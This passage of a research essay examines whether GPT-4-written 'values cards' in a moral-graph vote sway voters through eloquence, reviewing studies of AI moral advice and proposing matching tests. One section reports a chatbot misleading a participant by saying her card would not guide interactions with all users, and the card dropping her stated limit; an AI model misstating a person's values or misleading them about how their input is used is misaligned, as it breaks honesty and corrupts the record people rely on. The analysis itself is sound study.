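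Organisers could instead count real transitions. By the method's own definition, someone who has lived by both values and no longer needs the first is the best judge of whether the second is wiser. If organisers asked every participant about such changes and found that 40 had moved from discipline to curiosity and 5 had moved the other way, those numbers would be some evidence that curiosity is wiser, and they would not depend on how well anyone told the story. They would still be hard to interpret, because people also change with age and fashion. Where voters need a story to understand the change, organisers could show them several short accounts by different people, including some who went the other way, so that one gifted storyteller could not decide the edge.

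## Value descriptions written by language models

GPT-4 wrote the values cards in the American trial, so every vote compared two pieces of AI writing. If people like AI writing in general, that helps both values equally. But GPT-4 could still distort a vote by writing better about some values than others, or by changing some values more than others when it wrote them up.

How far uneven writing could sway a vote depends partly on how much people like AI writing about morality. Several researchers have measured this by hiding who wrote each text, though none asked which text was wiser.

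### Blind comparisons with human writers

In a moral Turing test, judges try to tell a machine's moral reasoning from a person's. A machine could fail by reasoning noticeably better than people do, so in another version the judges decide whose reasoning is better. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues tried both versions with GPT-4 in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024).

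The researchers used ten descriptions of misbehaviour, ranging from shooting a dog to wearing a T-shirt at a funeral. Students in an introductory philosophy course explained in a few sentences why each act was or wasn't wrong, and raters picked the best answers from 68 students. GPT-4 answered the same question in at most 600 characters, and the researchers kept its first attempt. They corrected the grammar in both sets of answers, cut phrases like "In my opinion", and adjusted the line spacing to make differences in length less obvious.

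Then 286 American adults compared the two passages in each pair, not knowing that a computer had written one of them. When the researchers later asked who the authors were, only seven guessed that a computer was involved. For each pair, participants answered ten questions, such as which writer was more virtuous, and could say that they had no preference. A participant's score on a question is the number of pairs in which they favoured GPT-4 minus the number in which they favoured the student, so it ranges from −10 to 10.

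| Question | Median score in GPT-4's favour |
|---|---|
| More intelligent | 3 |
| More rational | 2 |
| Agree with more | 2 |
| More trustworthy | 1 |
| More virtuous | 1 |
| A better person | 1 |
| Fairer | 1 |
| More compassionate | 0 |
| Less biased | 0 |
| Less emotional | 0 |
| Average of all ten | 1.4 |

Someone who always had a preference would score 1.4 by choosing GPT-4 57% of the time and the student 43%. Aharoni and colleagues call the effect large, but their measure mostly reflects how consistently people preferred GPT-4, not how strongly. The score for "wiser" is also hard to estimate, because "more intelligent" and "more virtuous" are both close to it in meaning, and GPT-4's lead was three times as large for "more intelligent" as for "more virtuous".

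The experiment cannot show whether people preferred GPT-4's style or its reasoning. One pair of passages is about a man who holds a passer-by at gunpoint because he wants money for drugs. The student wrote that the gunman had hurt an innocent, hard-working man, although the description mentions neither an injury nor a job. GPT-4 wrote about the threat to the victim's life and his right to safety, and added that spending the money on drugs would prolong a cycle of addiction. A reader might prefer GPT-4's passage because it is smoother, because it sticks closer to the facts, or because it gives an extra reason. GPT-4's passages were also a quarter longer on average (405 characters against 324).

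After learning that a computer had written one passage in each pair, 80% of participants correctly identified it more than half the time. About 70% said that the passages differed in word choice, and the same share mentioned length. Aharoni and colleagues acknowledge that style and content may be hard to separate, since people use word choice to work out what a message means. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply in the same journal, attributes the result to style.

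Rewriting the passages would help to show whether people were responding to style or reasoning. GPT-4 could polish the students' answers without adding reasons, and students could put GPT-4's reasons into their own words. Style was responsible if the polished answers then did as well as GPT-4's, whereas reasoning was if people still preferred GPT-4's reasons in the students' words.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tried another way to hold style constant. They compared GPT-4's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column The Ethicist, and gave GPT-4 one of his replies as an example to imitate. All 20 dilemmas appeared after the model's release, so his answers could not have been in its training data.

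People who rated single replies for usefulness, from 1 to 7, gave the two sources about the same scores. But those who saw both replies side by side chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. This preference came mainly from people recruited online, who chose GPT-4's reply 59.6% of the time. Business students chose it 51.3% of the time and a panel of academics and clergy 55.5%, but both preferences could easily be chance. Only 11 panel members compared replies side by side.

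The choices are more relevant than the ratings because people voting on wisdom also compare two texts. People chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's 57% of the time, about the same as in the comparison with students, even though Appiah is a professional writer and GPT-4 was imitating him. This is some evidence that people like more than GPT-4's style. However, one example may not be enough to make GPT-4 write like Appiah, and people may find advice useful because it is easy to act on, which has little to do with wisdom.

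In 2025, Dillion and colleagues compared a later model, GPT-4o, with the same column. People rated its advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than the expert's, according to Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. The rating of thoughtfulness is perhaps the closest anyone has come to asking about wisdom. But Meincke and colleagues point out that some of the columns may have appeared before GPT-4o's training data ended, so the data may have included Appiah's answers.

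AI writing can do even better when developers train a model to win agreement. *Toward building deliberative digital media* describes a DeepMind model trained to write statements that most members of a divided group will accept. Participants preferred its statements to human-written ones more than 65% of the time. A values card is instead meant to describe what one person cares about. But OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly on people's choices between responses, so it may write agreeable descriptions without being asked.

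All of these figures are for old models. Even the studies published in 2026 used GPT-4, GPT-4o or something earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated the test with a current model. Newer models probably write better, which should strengthen the preference. But people have read far more AI writing since 2023, and some may have come to dislike its recurring patterns.

GPT-4's advantage may also depend on the subject. Five of the acts in Aharoni and colleagues' experiment caused harm and five only broke a convention. GPT-4's median lead was 0.9 out of 5 for the harmful acts and 0.4 for the others, equivalent to being chosen 59% and 54% of the time. GPT-4 may have written better about harm, or the students may have written worse about it. GPT-4 also had no lead on compassion. If the same is true of values cards, its style would help a value about thinking clearly more than one about tenderness.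 This is a guess, because participants read condemnations of bad acts, not descriptions of good values.

### Advice without reasons

People may also follow AI advice without being persuaded by its arguments. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* reports an experiment in which 1,269 people read advice on whether to push the man in the footbridge version of the trolley problem. All the advice came from ChatGPT, but half of the participants believed it came from a "moral advisor". The table shows how many then said pushing the man was right.

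| Advice | After advice to push | After advice not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without one | 77% | 23% |
| "Moral advisor", with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| "Moral advisor", without one | 78% | 19% |

The direction of the advice made a very large difference, but adding an argument made almost none. The researchers counted only people who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was, so the advice probably looks more influential than it would be among less attentive readers. But this applies equally to advice with and without an argument, so it does not explain why adding one made so little difference.

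Landes and colleagues found much the same for everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 after a website offers $300. In their third study, 663 people in Britain answered a dilemma, read advice to take the selfish option and answered again. Some of the advice gave good reasons, some only restated the dilemma at about the same length, and some gave absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated when they sell too cheaply.

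Advice without reasons moved people toward the advised answer by roughly a fifth of a standard deviation, and advice with good reasons was no more persuasive. Advice with absurd reasons moved them about as far in the opposite direction. Participants noticed the good reasons and said these made them rethink more, but their answers hardly reflected this. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if it does, follow it.

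*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) did find that reasons made a difference. The researchers divided 165 people in Russia into four groups, two of which answered moral dilemmas aloud after hearing a synthetic voice that they took to be an AI. People in these two groups conformed much more (by 0.8 standard deviations) when the voice added a sentence or two of philosophy, such as an appeal to the principle of double effect. The researchers had deliberately chosen answers for the voice that most people reject. People may need some justification before they go along with an unpopular answer, whereas they already regard both answers to the bridge dilemma as defensible.

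These experiments are more relevant to transition stories, whose narrators take a side, than to values cards, which contain no line telling the voter to choose them. But the "good enough" check could matter for cards too. GPT-4 seldom writes anything as silly as the sentient laptop, so nearly all its cards would pass. Voters might therefore be good at rejecting ridiculous values but much worse at ranking two sensible ones.

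### Knowing who wrote the text

The preference for AI writing can disappear when people know its source. In Meincke and colleagues' main experiment, 642 people considered the Ethicist dilemmas. Before seeing any advice, 27% said they would rather get it from an AI than from a human expert. People who read both replies with accurate labels chose the AI's 47% of the time, and those who read them without labels chose it 54% of the time. The 27% and 47% figures are hard to compare because the first group said whose advice they wanted and the second said which advice was more useful. The labelled and unlabelled groups answered the same question, so the label seems to have lowered the AI's share by about seven points.

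In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) found that labeling a text as AI-written also made people less likely to choose it when they compared literary style. They used *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells the same story in 99 ways, and had GPT-4 write versions of 30 of them. Then 556 people judged which version better matched a named style, such as a sonnet or a dream. They chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time with no labels, 47.8% with accurate labels, and 61.5% with swapped labels, which presented GPT-4's version as human-written and Queneau's as AI-written.

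The writing can't explain the 13.7-point gap between the two labelled conditions, because people read the same passages in both. But the gap may exaggerate the effect of the word "human", because the human label also named Queneau and some participants may have been deferring to a famous author. The researchers tested plainer labels only on language models acting as judges. The models were even more biased than people in the main experiment, with a gap of 34.3 points, and the plainer labels made little difference.

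In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) showed 153 people justifications for answers to moral and practical dilemmas, some written by humans and some by two models from the GPT-3.5 family. Participants identified the author correctly 64% of the time for the older model and 71% for the newer one. They tended to agree less with justifications they believed an AI had written, regardless of who had actually written them.

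Participants may have disliked an answer first and then blamed a machine for it, so that result does not prove that suspecting an AI made them disagree. Haverals and Martin avoided this problem by assigning the labels at random. Garcia and colleagues also found that people agreed more with the newer model than with humans about the most emotionally difficult dilemmas, but their measure of agreement included the yes-or-no answer as well as the justification. The model was less willing than people to endorse sacrificing someone by hand, so participants may have been agreeing with its verdicts rather than judging its writing better.

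Author labels can change how people rate a text without changing what they decide. In their first study, Landes and colleagues described the same advice as coming from either a human philosopher or a language model. People rated the philosopher as more trustworthy, but the advice was equally persuasive under either label.

In the American trial, participants had just talked to a chatbot and received a card from it, so they could assume that it had written the other cards too. Any prejudice against AI writing would then apply to all the cards. It would become a serious problem if organisers mixed AI-written and human-written cards and voters could tell them apart. The prejudice might also put particular values at a disadvantage. Garcia and colleagues found that people tended to disagree with cost-benefit language like "lives" and "save", possibly because they expected an AI to reason that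 way. A card about weighing consequences could therefore lose votes because it sounded AI-written, even if a person wrote it.

### What the "Religious Adherence" card left out

GPT-4 can also change the value people vote on. The clearest published case is the interview about abortion in which the participant accepted the "Religious Adherence" card only for fellow Christians. Klingefjord and colleagues printed the whole conversation, so readers can compare what she told the chatbot with the card's text.

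| What the participant said | What the card says |
|---|---|
| Life is sacred, and abortion is murder | Nothing about life |
| The Bible shows Christians what to do in almost any situation | "SITUATIONS where the user's religious beliefs guide their decisions" |
| She thinks of how others would feel, not just of herself | Nothing about other people |
| She was scared and worried when she thought she was pregnant | "FEELINGS of loyalty and blessing when adhering to religious principles" |
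| She had not fully considered the outcome of her actions | "CONSEQUENCES of not adhering to religious beliefs" |
| She could not encourage a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith | Help for users with their own religious beliefs, whatever these are |

Klingefjord and colleagues would defend the first omission, because the interview is supposed to find the values behind political statements. Omitting the third row is harder to defend, because concern for how others feel is the kind of thing the method is meant to find, and she brought it up when the chatbot asked what she attended to.

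Her messages do not mention loyalty or blessing. GPT-4 may have made them up, or the software may have matched her with a card from someone else's interview. The card also changes her point about consequences. She regretted not thinking ahead, but the card directs ChatGPT's attention to what happens to people who do not follow their religion, which sounds more like a warning.

Some of the wording the card appears to take from her came from GPT-4. In its first reply, the chatbot said she seemed to believe in "aligning actions according to religious teachings". Much later, it asked whether consulting the Bible helped her feel more aligned with her values, and she said it did. The card then listed "ACTIONS that align with the user's religious beliefs". Someone checking the card against the transcript would find support for that line in her answer.

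The most serious change is that the card leaves out the limit to Christians, because she asked for it three times. After her first objection, the chatbot told her that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users". This was misleading, since the exercise was meant to find values for training a model that anyone might use. When she objected again, the chatbot asked her to consider only her own interactions with ChatGPT. Her final, qualified yes answered that question, so she never approved the card for training a model that other people would use.

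Klingefjord and colleagues merge two cards only if both would have people attend to the same things. By that rule, GPT-4 wrote down a different value rather than rewording the participant's. If a Buddhist asked for advice, a chatbot following the card would look for ways to support the user's Buddhism, and one following the participant's value would not.

The question was about a Christian girl, so the limit makes no difference in her case. It matters once developers apply the value to other people, as Klingefjord and colleagues hope to do with the cards. The interview is also unlikely to be typical, since they printed it because the participant's opening message scored highest for ideology of all responses to the abortion question. How often cards misstate the values of less combative people is unknown.

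The change could have affected the votes in either direction. A Muslim or secular voter might accept the card but reject what the participant believed, which would make her value look more widely acceptable than it is. Someone who shared her faith might find the card bland, or object to it for the reason she gave. The card lost to "Faith-anchored personal growth", but that is weak evidence of how her own value would have done, because nobody voted on it.

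This kind of smoothing probably affects some values more than others. Wanting ChatGPT to help people make up their own minds is a value that already applies to everyone, so a tactful writer has little to remove. But a value that holds only within one faith or community, or implies that others are mistaken, loses the part that makes it distinctive. Voters would then see a diluted version of such values, while seeing the more universal ones more or less as their supporters hold them.

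### Whether models misstate some people more than others

One interview cannot show that this happens regularly. A direct test would have people explain their values, have a model restate them, and compare the model's errors across religions, political views and levels of education. Nobody appears to have published such a test by late 2026. The nearest studies had models infer or predict people's values rather than restate them.

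In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people text a chatbot about their daily lives for a month. A language model then used the conversations to predict how each person would answer a standard questionnaire on 19 values. Its predictions agreed moderately with people's answers, but it tended to overestimate how much they cared about self-direction and underestimate how much they cared about tradition.

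The abortion interview gives reason to worry about a shift in that direction, because the card that beat "Religious Adherence" stresses personal conscience, which moves from tradition towards self-direction. But voters, not GPT-4, chose the winner, and 20 people are too few to show a general pattern. Casual conversation may also bring out self-direction more than tradition, since people text about their plans more often than about customs they take for granted. A values interview should reduce that problem because it asks about values directly.

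Thirteen of the 20 participants finished the study convinced that AI can understand human values. This suggests that people's approval is a weak test of whether a model has described them accurately. People can recognise themselves in a slightly altered description, especially if the change flatters them. This is also a reason for caution about participants' high approval of merged cards in the American trial.

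Yun and colleagues' participants were happiest with replies written on their behalf when the model matched both what they would have said and how strongly they would have said it. Models seem to be poor at matching strength. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment in which two OpenAI models predicted how 940 people would rate 60 situations. The predictions correlated highly with the real averages but were clearly off in 52 of the 60 cases. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse.

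A model can therefore correctly predict the direction of people's views but get their strength wrong. A values card it writes might describe a participant's mild preference as something they cherish. Checking only for missing or reversed ideas would not catch this mistake.

### One writer instead of 500

The main argument for having GPT-4 write the cards is that it writes them all fluently, while people differ greatly in how well they write. If participants wrote their own, a teacher's card would probably read better than one by someone who left school at 16 or learned English as an adult. Since education is related to people's politics and religion, the cards for some values would be better written than the cards for others.

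This is a good argument about fluency, and having GPT-4 write the cards is probably fairer than having participants write them unaided, but it does not make the cards equally faithful to what participants think. When someone gives the chatbot only short answers, GPT-4 has to fill in the rest, so the card may be just as polished as one based on detailed answers but contain less of that person's thinking. Differences in skill would still affect how much of each card comes from the participant, and voters would have no way of seeing this.

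A single author can also make errors that all favor the same value. Suppose there are 20 pairs of cards, each with one card about autonomy and one about tradition, and the public is evenly split between the two values. If 40 different people wrote the cards, and their skill was unrelated to which value they wrote about, autonomy would have the better-written card in about half of the pairs. But if one model wrote all the cards and consistently described autonomy slightly better, autonomy would win all 20 pairs given enough voters. The graph would then look consistent only because the same model wrote every card.

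Which of these problems is worse depends on how strongly writing skill is related to people's values, and on how uneven the model is. Nobody has measured either for values cards. Organisers could at least make the cards more faithful by checking them against cases instead of asking participants whether a card sounds right. After writing a card, the software could work out what it implies for several users and show the participant the results. For "Religious Adherence", one of those users might be a Muslim considering an abortion. The participant would have seen that, under the card, ChatGPT should support that user's faith, and the software could have refused the card until it included the participant's limit.

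## Is eloquence a bias or a sign of wisdom?

A voter who prefers the better-written of two values cards is making a mistake only if good writing has nothing to do with how wise a value is. Experiments can show that wording changes votes, but not whether it should. Organisers could treat eloquence as a bias to remove, as evidence that the value is a good one, or as part of the value itself.

### Eloquence as contamination

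Suppose someone explains a value in Swahili and two translators put it into English, one gracefully and one clumsily. If voters judge the graceful version wiser, they are giving the value credit for the translator's skill, because the speaker lives by the same value whichever translation they read.

Klingefjord and colleagues' definition of "wiser" supports this view, because it concerns people who have already learned to choose by a value. By then they aren't consulting a card, so its wording no longer matters. Klingefjord and colleagues also want to identify which group of people shares a value, which would make little sense if every rewording created a new value.

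Voters would probably reject the influence of style if they noticed it, as the students who rated rhyming sayings more accurate did. But they may not notice it easily, because ease of reading affects judgments of both beauty and truth. Schwarz argues that people are therefore likely to find the same text beautiful and true, even when something incidental made it easy to read. Voters could then mistake enjoying a sentence for agreeing with it.

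Edelman and colleagues worry similarly about AI systems that suggest values to their users. If a user is satisfied with a suggestion, the system may have described the user's values well or subtly manipulated the user, "with no clear way to tell the difference". They propose restricting what can count as a value, much as a programming language's type system restricts what a programmer can write. But two lists of attentional policies can both fit the required format and still differ greatly in how appealing their wording is.

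The main difficulty with regarding eloquence as contamination is that voters never see a value without any wording, and a badly written card conceals the value. So even organisers who hold this view have to make every card clear enough to understand. They should worry only about eloquence beyond that point, though it is hard to say exactly where that point is.

### Eloquence as evidence

People who understand a value well can usually explain how to act on it, while people who have only picked up a slogan may struggle to. If clear writing tends to follow clear thinking, voters who favour the clearer card are relying on reasonable evidence.

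In *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Unkelbach (2010) defend a similar claim about factual statements. They adopt the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable enough process, and they count a process as reliable enough if it does better than chance. The believer need not know why the process works. For example, German students who have heard of San Diego but not San Antonio can justifiably guess that San Diego is bigger, because people tend to hear more about big cities.

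Their argument about fluency uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for working out how likely something is in light of evidence. If repetition makes true and false statements fluent equally often, then among the statements a person has met before,

p(true | fluent) = p(true).

A fluent statement is more likely to be true than false if more than half of the statements a person has come across are true. Reber and Unkelbach think this condition usually holds, because speakers mostly say what they believe. They add that true statements may well be more fluent than false ones. A fact has one true version and many possible false ones, so people should hear the true version more often than any particular false one. True statements also fit together, which makes them easier to process.

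In one cited experiment, students judged about 60% of repeated statements to be true. If 90% of such statements really were true, this habit would give the right answer 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). That is better than chance, but someone who called every statement true would be right 90% of the time. In this calculation, fluency doesn't help distinguish true statements from false ones, so the habit beats chance only because most of what people hear is true.

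That is no help to someone choosing between two cards, who needs the clearer card to be the wiser one more often than not. Suppose that a share *a* of wiser cards are clear, and a share *b* of less wise cards, and that the clarity of one card in a pair is unrelated to the clarity of the other. When a voter sees one clear card and one unclear card, the chance that the clear one is wiser is

*a*(1 − *b*) / (*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*)).

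When only one of two cards is clear, that card is more likely than not to be the wiser one only if wiser cards are clear more often than less wise ones. For example, if 60% of wiser cards and 40% of less wise cards are clear, the clear card is the wiser one about 69% of the time.

When people write their own cards, the wiser cards may well be clear more often than the less wise ones, since it is hard to write clearly about something one only half understands. A language model removes most of that difficulty. If it makes 95% of both kinds of card clear, the few remaining differences in clarity don't help voters identify the wiser card. If it makes 95% of the less wise cards clear but only 90% of the wiser ones, then when one card is clear and the other isn't, the clear one is wiser only 32% of the time. A small difference in how well the model writes the two kinds of card could therefore turn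 clarity from a useful clue into a misleading one, even though nearly every card is clear.

Reber and Unkelbach make an exception for advertising and political campaigns, which can repeat false claims until they feel familiar. They wrote long before GPT-4, but text polished by AI raises the same problem, because its ease of reading no longer comes from the process that made ease a good sign.

Voters may keep trusting clarity anyway. Reber and Unkelbach think people learn from experience that easily processed statements tend to be true. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* reports some support for this kind of account. Repetition made information seem both truer and more fake, which is hard to explain if ease simply makes things seem good. People can also unlearn the link between ease and truth. In the experiments that showed this, participants first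 saw statements they could recognise as true or false, but voters have no agreed set of wise and unwise values to practise on.

Unlike the factual statements in the argument, values often can't be checked in an agreed way. Reber and Unkelbach suggest that people who live in a monarchy may be more likely to accept that monarchy is a good form of government, partly because the idea is familiar. If voters judge values in the same way, how easily they process a value will partly reflect where they grew up. That would work against the purpose of the moral graph. Klingefjord and colleagues want to use it to find the "forward edge" of moral learning rather than the "fat middle of wisdom", and the values most familiar to voters are more likely to be in the middle.

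### Eloquence as part of the value

Both views assume that a value exists before someone finds words for it. Charles Taylor, whose philosophy Klingefjord and colleagues build on, questions this in his essay "What Is Human Agency?" (1977).

The essay distinguishes weak from strong evaluation of desires. Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, illustrates the difference with a day at the beach. Choosing vanilla ice cream over strawberry is weak evaluation, because neither desire is worthier. Leaving the ice cream to save a drowning child involves strong evaluation, because the person regards one desire as worthier. Strong evaluation relies on contrasts such as noble and base, or profound and superficial, so a person's vocabulary affects which distinctions they can draw.

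*So what is it I'm trying to say exactly?* (Carrigan, 2013) quotes a passage in which Taylor contrasts calling a table brown, which doesn't change the table, with putting a confused or half-formed concern into words. The second kind of description "does not leave its object unchanged", because it shapes the person's sense of what they want or find important. Carrigan recognised this from struggling to explain his doctoral thesis, because repeatedly trying to express his idea helped him understand it better.

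Someone may feel a vague unease about leaving a dull job that could become either loyalty or timidity, depending on how they describe it. Calling it loyalty may lead them to notice how much their colleagues depend on them, while calling it timidity may lead them to notice the chances they have let go.

A card could do the same for a voter, who might read a well-worded policy and recognise a concern they had never managed to express. A flat version of the same policy would have meant little to them. If they then judge the value wiser, they have understood something, and it would be odd to call their vote biased.

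Taylor does not think that describing a concern well makes the description correct, so an eloquent card could still describe a self-deception. In another essay, *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, he argues that people change as they come to understand themselves more clearly, but that they can still be wrong about themselves, for example through self-delusion. Meijer also quotes him as saying that the standards involved in strong evaluation are independent of a person's desires and choices.

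It is also unclear how far Taylor's argument applies to the cards. He is writing about people who find words for their own concerns, but GPT-4 drafted the cards and other people voted on them. He does not specify which rewordings change a concern and which only make it sound better. Scripter (2013), in *Moral Articulacy*, complains that Taylor leaves articulation "woefully under-articulated".

### A test based on the rules for merging cards

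The moral graph's software already has to decide when two texts state the same value. It merges two cards only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Someone told to attend to the items on one list would attend to exactly the same things as someone given the other list.
2. A participant who articulated one card would feel that the other fully captures what they care about.
3. The cards have roughly the same level of detail.
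4. The people behind the cards would regard any difference between the lists as an oversight, and would agree to update both cards to match.

The first condition gives a working test, which is whether two texts would direct a person's attention to exactly the same things. If they would, they state the same value, and any change in a person's vote between them is due to presentation. In the earlier notation, whatever affects attention belongs to *v*, and the rest of the wording belongs to *t*.

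The other conditions are less suitable for this purpose. The second depends on how people feel about a text, so a card might pass because it is well written. The third would separate a general card from one that only spells out what the general card already implied. The fourth allows the lists to differ, as long as their authors would correct the difference.

"Exactly the same things" can't be literal, since even two people with the same card will notice different things. One solution is to give people a card and a transcript of a conversation, and ask them to mark what the card would lead them to attend to. The two versions pass if people with different versions agree about as often as people with the same version do.

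The table applies the test to an invented card for listening to a friend in distress. The card is titled "Patient Listening" and has two policies, "PAUSES before they say more" and "REQUESTS for advice, not comfort".

| Edit | New wording | Same value? |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "REQUESTS for guidance, not comfort" | Yes |
| Added example | "REQUESTS for advice, not comfort, such as 'What would you do?'" | Probably |
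| Added policy | "SIGNS that they are tired" | No |
| More moving title | "No One Should Cry Alone" | Depends on what readers take from it |

The synonym is the easiest case because a listener would notice the same requests under either word. But other synonyms could change what listeners notice. If "SILENCES" replaced "PAUSES", some might ignore a half-second break.

The example is harder to classify because the policy already covers the question "What would you do?" In principle, the longer version adds nothing, but in practice an example can remind people of cases they would have overlooked. If listeners with the shorter card would recognise the question as a request for advice anyway, the example changes only the presentation. A less obvious example, such as a friend sending a link to a job advert, would probably add content.

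Adding a policy about tiredness changes the value. If the new card then wins more votes, voters may have cared about tiredness, or they may have been impressed by a longer list. When attention stays the same, a change in the vote must come from presentation or chance, but when attention changes, presentation may still have contributed.

The merging software ignores titles, so it would treat the retitled card as identical. But "No One Should Cry Alone" might lead voters to look for tears or loneliness, neither of which is on the list. Organisers should therefore apply the test to the whole card. If the new title makes people like the card more but doesn't change what they mark in the transcript, the title is only presentation.

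### Where the test fails

Metaphors can direct attention to things that no list fully covers. The published card "Embodied Authenticity" includes "MOMENTS when words resonate in my body". A plain version might mention a relaxed chest or a steady voice, but someone who lives by this value might say that "resonate" helps them recognise other signs too. Marking transcripts avoids the need for a complete list, but two versions that match in every conversation the organisers try could still differ in others.

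Readers may also disagree about whether two texts mean the same thing. Replacing "conscience" with "inner sense of right and wrong" might make no difference to a secular reader, but a Catholic might object that conscience must be formed by Church teaching, and would consult that teaching as well as a feeling. The Catholic would then see a change in content where the secular reader sees only a change in wording. The judgments of the language model that compared cards in the trial may have been closer to one of these readers' than to the other's. Organisers could instead require that each major group of voters consider the two texts equivalent, although they would have to decide which groups to check.

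People can also attend to the same things for different reasons. A friend and a salesperson might both watch for pauses before someone says more, the friend out of respect and the salesperson to close a deal. For Taylor these are different values, because only the friend regards the attention as worthy in itself. Klingefjord and colleagues agree in principle, since they exclude policies that are merely instrumental, but a list of things to notice may not reveal the difference. A summary that mentions respect could therefore be stating part of the value, even if mentioning it doesn't change what anyone attends to. Asking the people whose values the cards describe whether the other version fully captures what they care about might catch this, but it would also let their taste in writing influence the answer again.

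Finally, two cards can list the same four things to pay attention to, while one makes the first sound much more important than the rest. People might mark the same lines of a transcript with either card but respond differently when two items conflict, so organisers would also need to ask which marked line matters most.

### Whether a tool should equalise eloquence

If eloquence is a bias, a tool that prepares cards for a vote should make them equally well written. It should improve the weaker card, because making the better one worse could leave voters unable to understand either.

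If eloquence is evidence of wisdom, whether to make the cards equally polished depends on who wrote them. When participants write their own cards, equalising the polish removes a clue to how well each person understands the value, though the clue may be weak because writing skill also reflects education. When a model writes the cards, differences in polish are little evidence of anyone's understanding, so removing them loses almost nothing, and leaving them in could mislead voters.

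Taylor's account is a reason to give people equal help with wording rather than to equalise their finished prose. Each participant should have a fair chance to find words that express their concern, and a tool should not replace those words without asking. The tool should also check any new wording against particular cases, since the participant's approval alone is a weak test.

The case for equalising the eloquence of cards written by a language model is strong, provided the tool's edits don't change what readers attend to or why. The tool could tone down the title "No One Should Cry Alone" if people mark the same lines without it and the participant agrees that nothing important is missing. It should keep "resonate" if the participant says that no plainer word would do, even though some voters will then choose the card because they like the word.

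## Writing competing values in matched form

Organisers who want two values cards to be equally well written have to edit both before anyone votes. Designers of personality tests have faced a similar problem since the 1950s, and their results suggest how much this kind of editing can achieve.

### Matched statements in personality tests

People taking a personality test tend to pick flattering answers. In 1953, the psychologist Allen Edwards asked one group of students how desirable various traits were, and another group whether the traits described them. According to Wikipedia's article *Social-desirability bias*, the two sets of answers were very highly correlated. Edwards then designed the Edwards Personal Preference Schedule, a test that pairs about equally desirable statements and asks people which one describes them better. People have less reason to answer dishonestly when neither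 answer is more flattering.

Edwards's pairs were well matched for Americans but not for everyone. Iwahara and Sugimura (1965), in *Application of the Edwards Personal Preference Schedule to Japanese*, measured how similar the two statements in each pair were in desirability, on a scale where 1 means they were always equally desirable and 0 means they were no more alike than statements from different pairs. The score was 0.85 in American data but 0.20 in Japan. A version with reworded statements scored about 0.7 in Japan. *The stability of social desirability judgments* (1958), from the University of British Columbia, reports that Hungarians rated order and aggression as more desirable, and affiliation as less desirable, than American and Canadian students did. Organisers who poll several groups therefore need to check the matching in each one.

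Matching can also fail within a group. Test designers usually have people rate statements one at a time, but two statements with the same rating may not seem equal side by side. Frick (2021), in *Modeling Faking in the Multidimensional Forced-Choice Format*, suggests that people may make finer distinctions when they compare statements directly, or that a statement's desirability may depend on what appears next to it.

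Frick reanalysed an experiment in which people ranked sets of three statements by how well each described them, once honestly and once while pretending to apply for a master's degree in psychology. For 592 people, the statements in all 20 sets were matched for desirability, as rated by 33 students. For another 652, seven of the sets contained one statement that was more desirable than the one it replaced. When pretending, people agreed more about the best ranking in each of the seven altered sets than in its matched original. But they also favoured some rankings in every matched set. For example, they avoided putting "I am often sad" first.

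This probably makes matching look less effective than it is, because the instructions listed the traits the university wanted, which gave people a reason to favour some statements over equally desirable ones. But *Spotting the "Ideal" Personality Response*, an experiment with 436 people, also found that people agreed slightly about the ideal answer in the most closely matched sets, and noticeably more in poorly matched ones. Matching seems to reduce the advantage of the more attractive statement without removing it.

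Organisers of a wisdom vote should match how well the cards are written without matching how good the values seem, which means departing from Edwards's method. His test was meant to find out what people are like, so the desirability of a statement was a distraction. But how good a value seems is close to what a wisdom vote is supposed to measure. If organisers edited two cards until people admired both values equally, they would remove the difference they were trying to measure.

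### Rewriting a pair of cards

Organisers could prepare a pair of cards in five steps:

1. Agree on the content with people who hold each value, as a rough list, before anyone writes a card.
2. Write both cards to one template, with the same number of attentional policies and a similar length, reading level and emotional tone.
3. Produce several renderings of each value.
4. Have holders of each value approve or reject every rendering.
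5. Pretest the writing on people who will not vote.

"Inspiring Discipline" and "Igniting Curiosity", the pair from the American trial, show what this involves. Klingefjord and colleagues published both cards with these policies:

| "Inspiring Discipline" | "Igniting Curiosity" |
|---|---|
| EXAMPLES of discipline that can inspire the user | MOMENTS when the user's eyes light up with interest |
| ROLE MODELS that embody discipline | SIGNS of genuine curiosity in the user |
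| STRATEGIES for instilling discipline | OPPORTUNITIES to guide the user towards their passions |
| SENSE OF ACHIEVEMENT that comes from disciplined actions | |

Some lines on each card overlap, so counting lines overstates the number of distinct policies. The discipline card has about three, because a role model is an example of discipline. The curiosity card has about two, because eyes lighting up are a sign of curiosity. The curiosity card's summary also says that ChatGPT should help users spark curiosity in other people. Moving that idea into the list gives each card three policies without adding anything new.

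The line about strategies is too vague to rewrite, so the organisers would have to ask someone who holds the value what it means. Suppose the answer is that people need routines. The matched cards might then be:

| | Discipline | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Encouraging Discipline | Encouraging Curiosity |
| Summary | Help the user become more disciplined. | Help the user become more curious. |
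| First policy | EXAMPLES of disciplined people the user could follow | SIGNS that a subject really interests the user |
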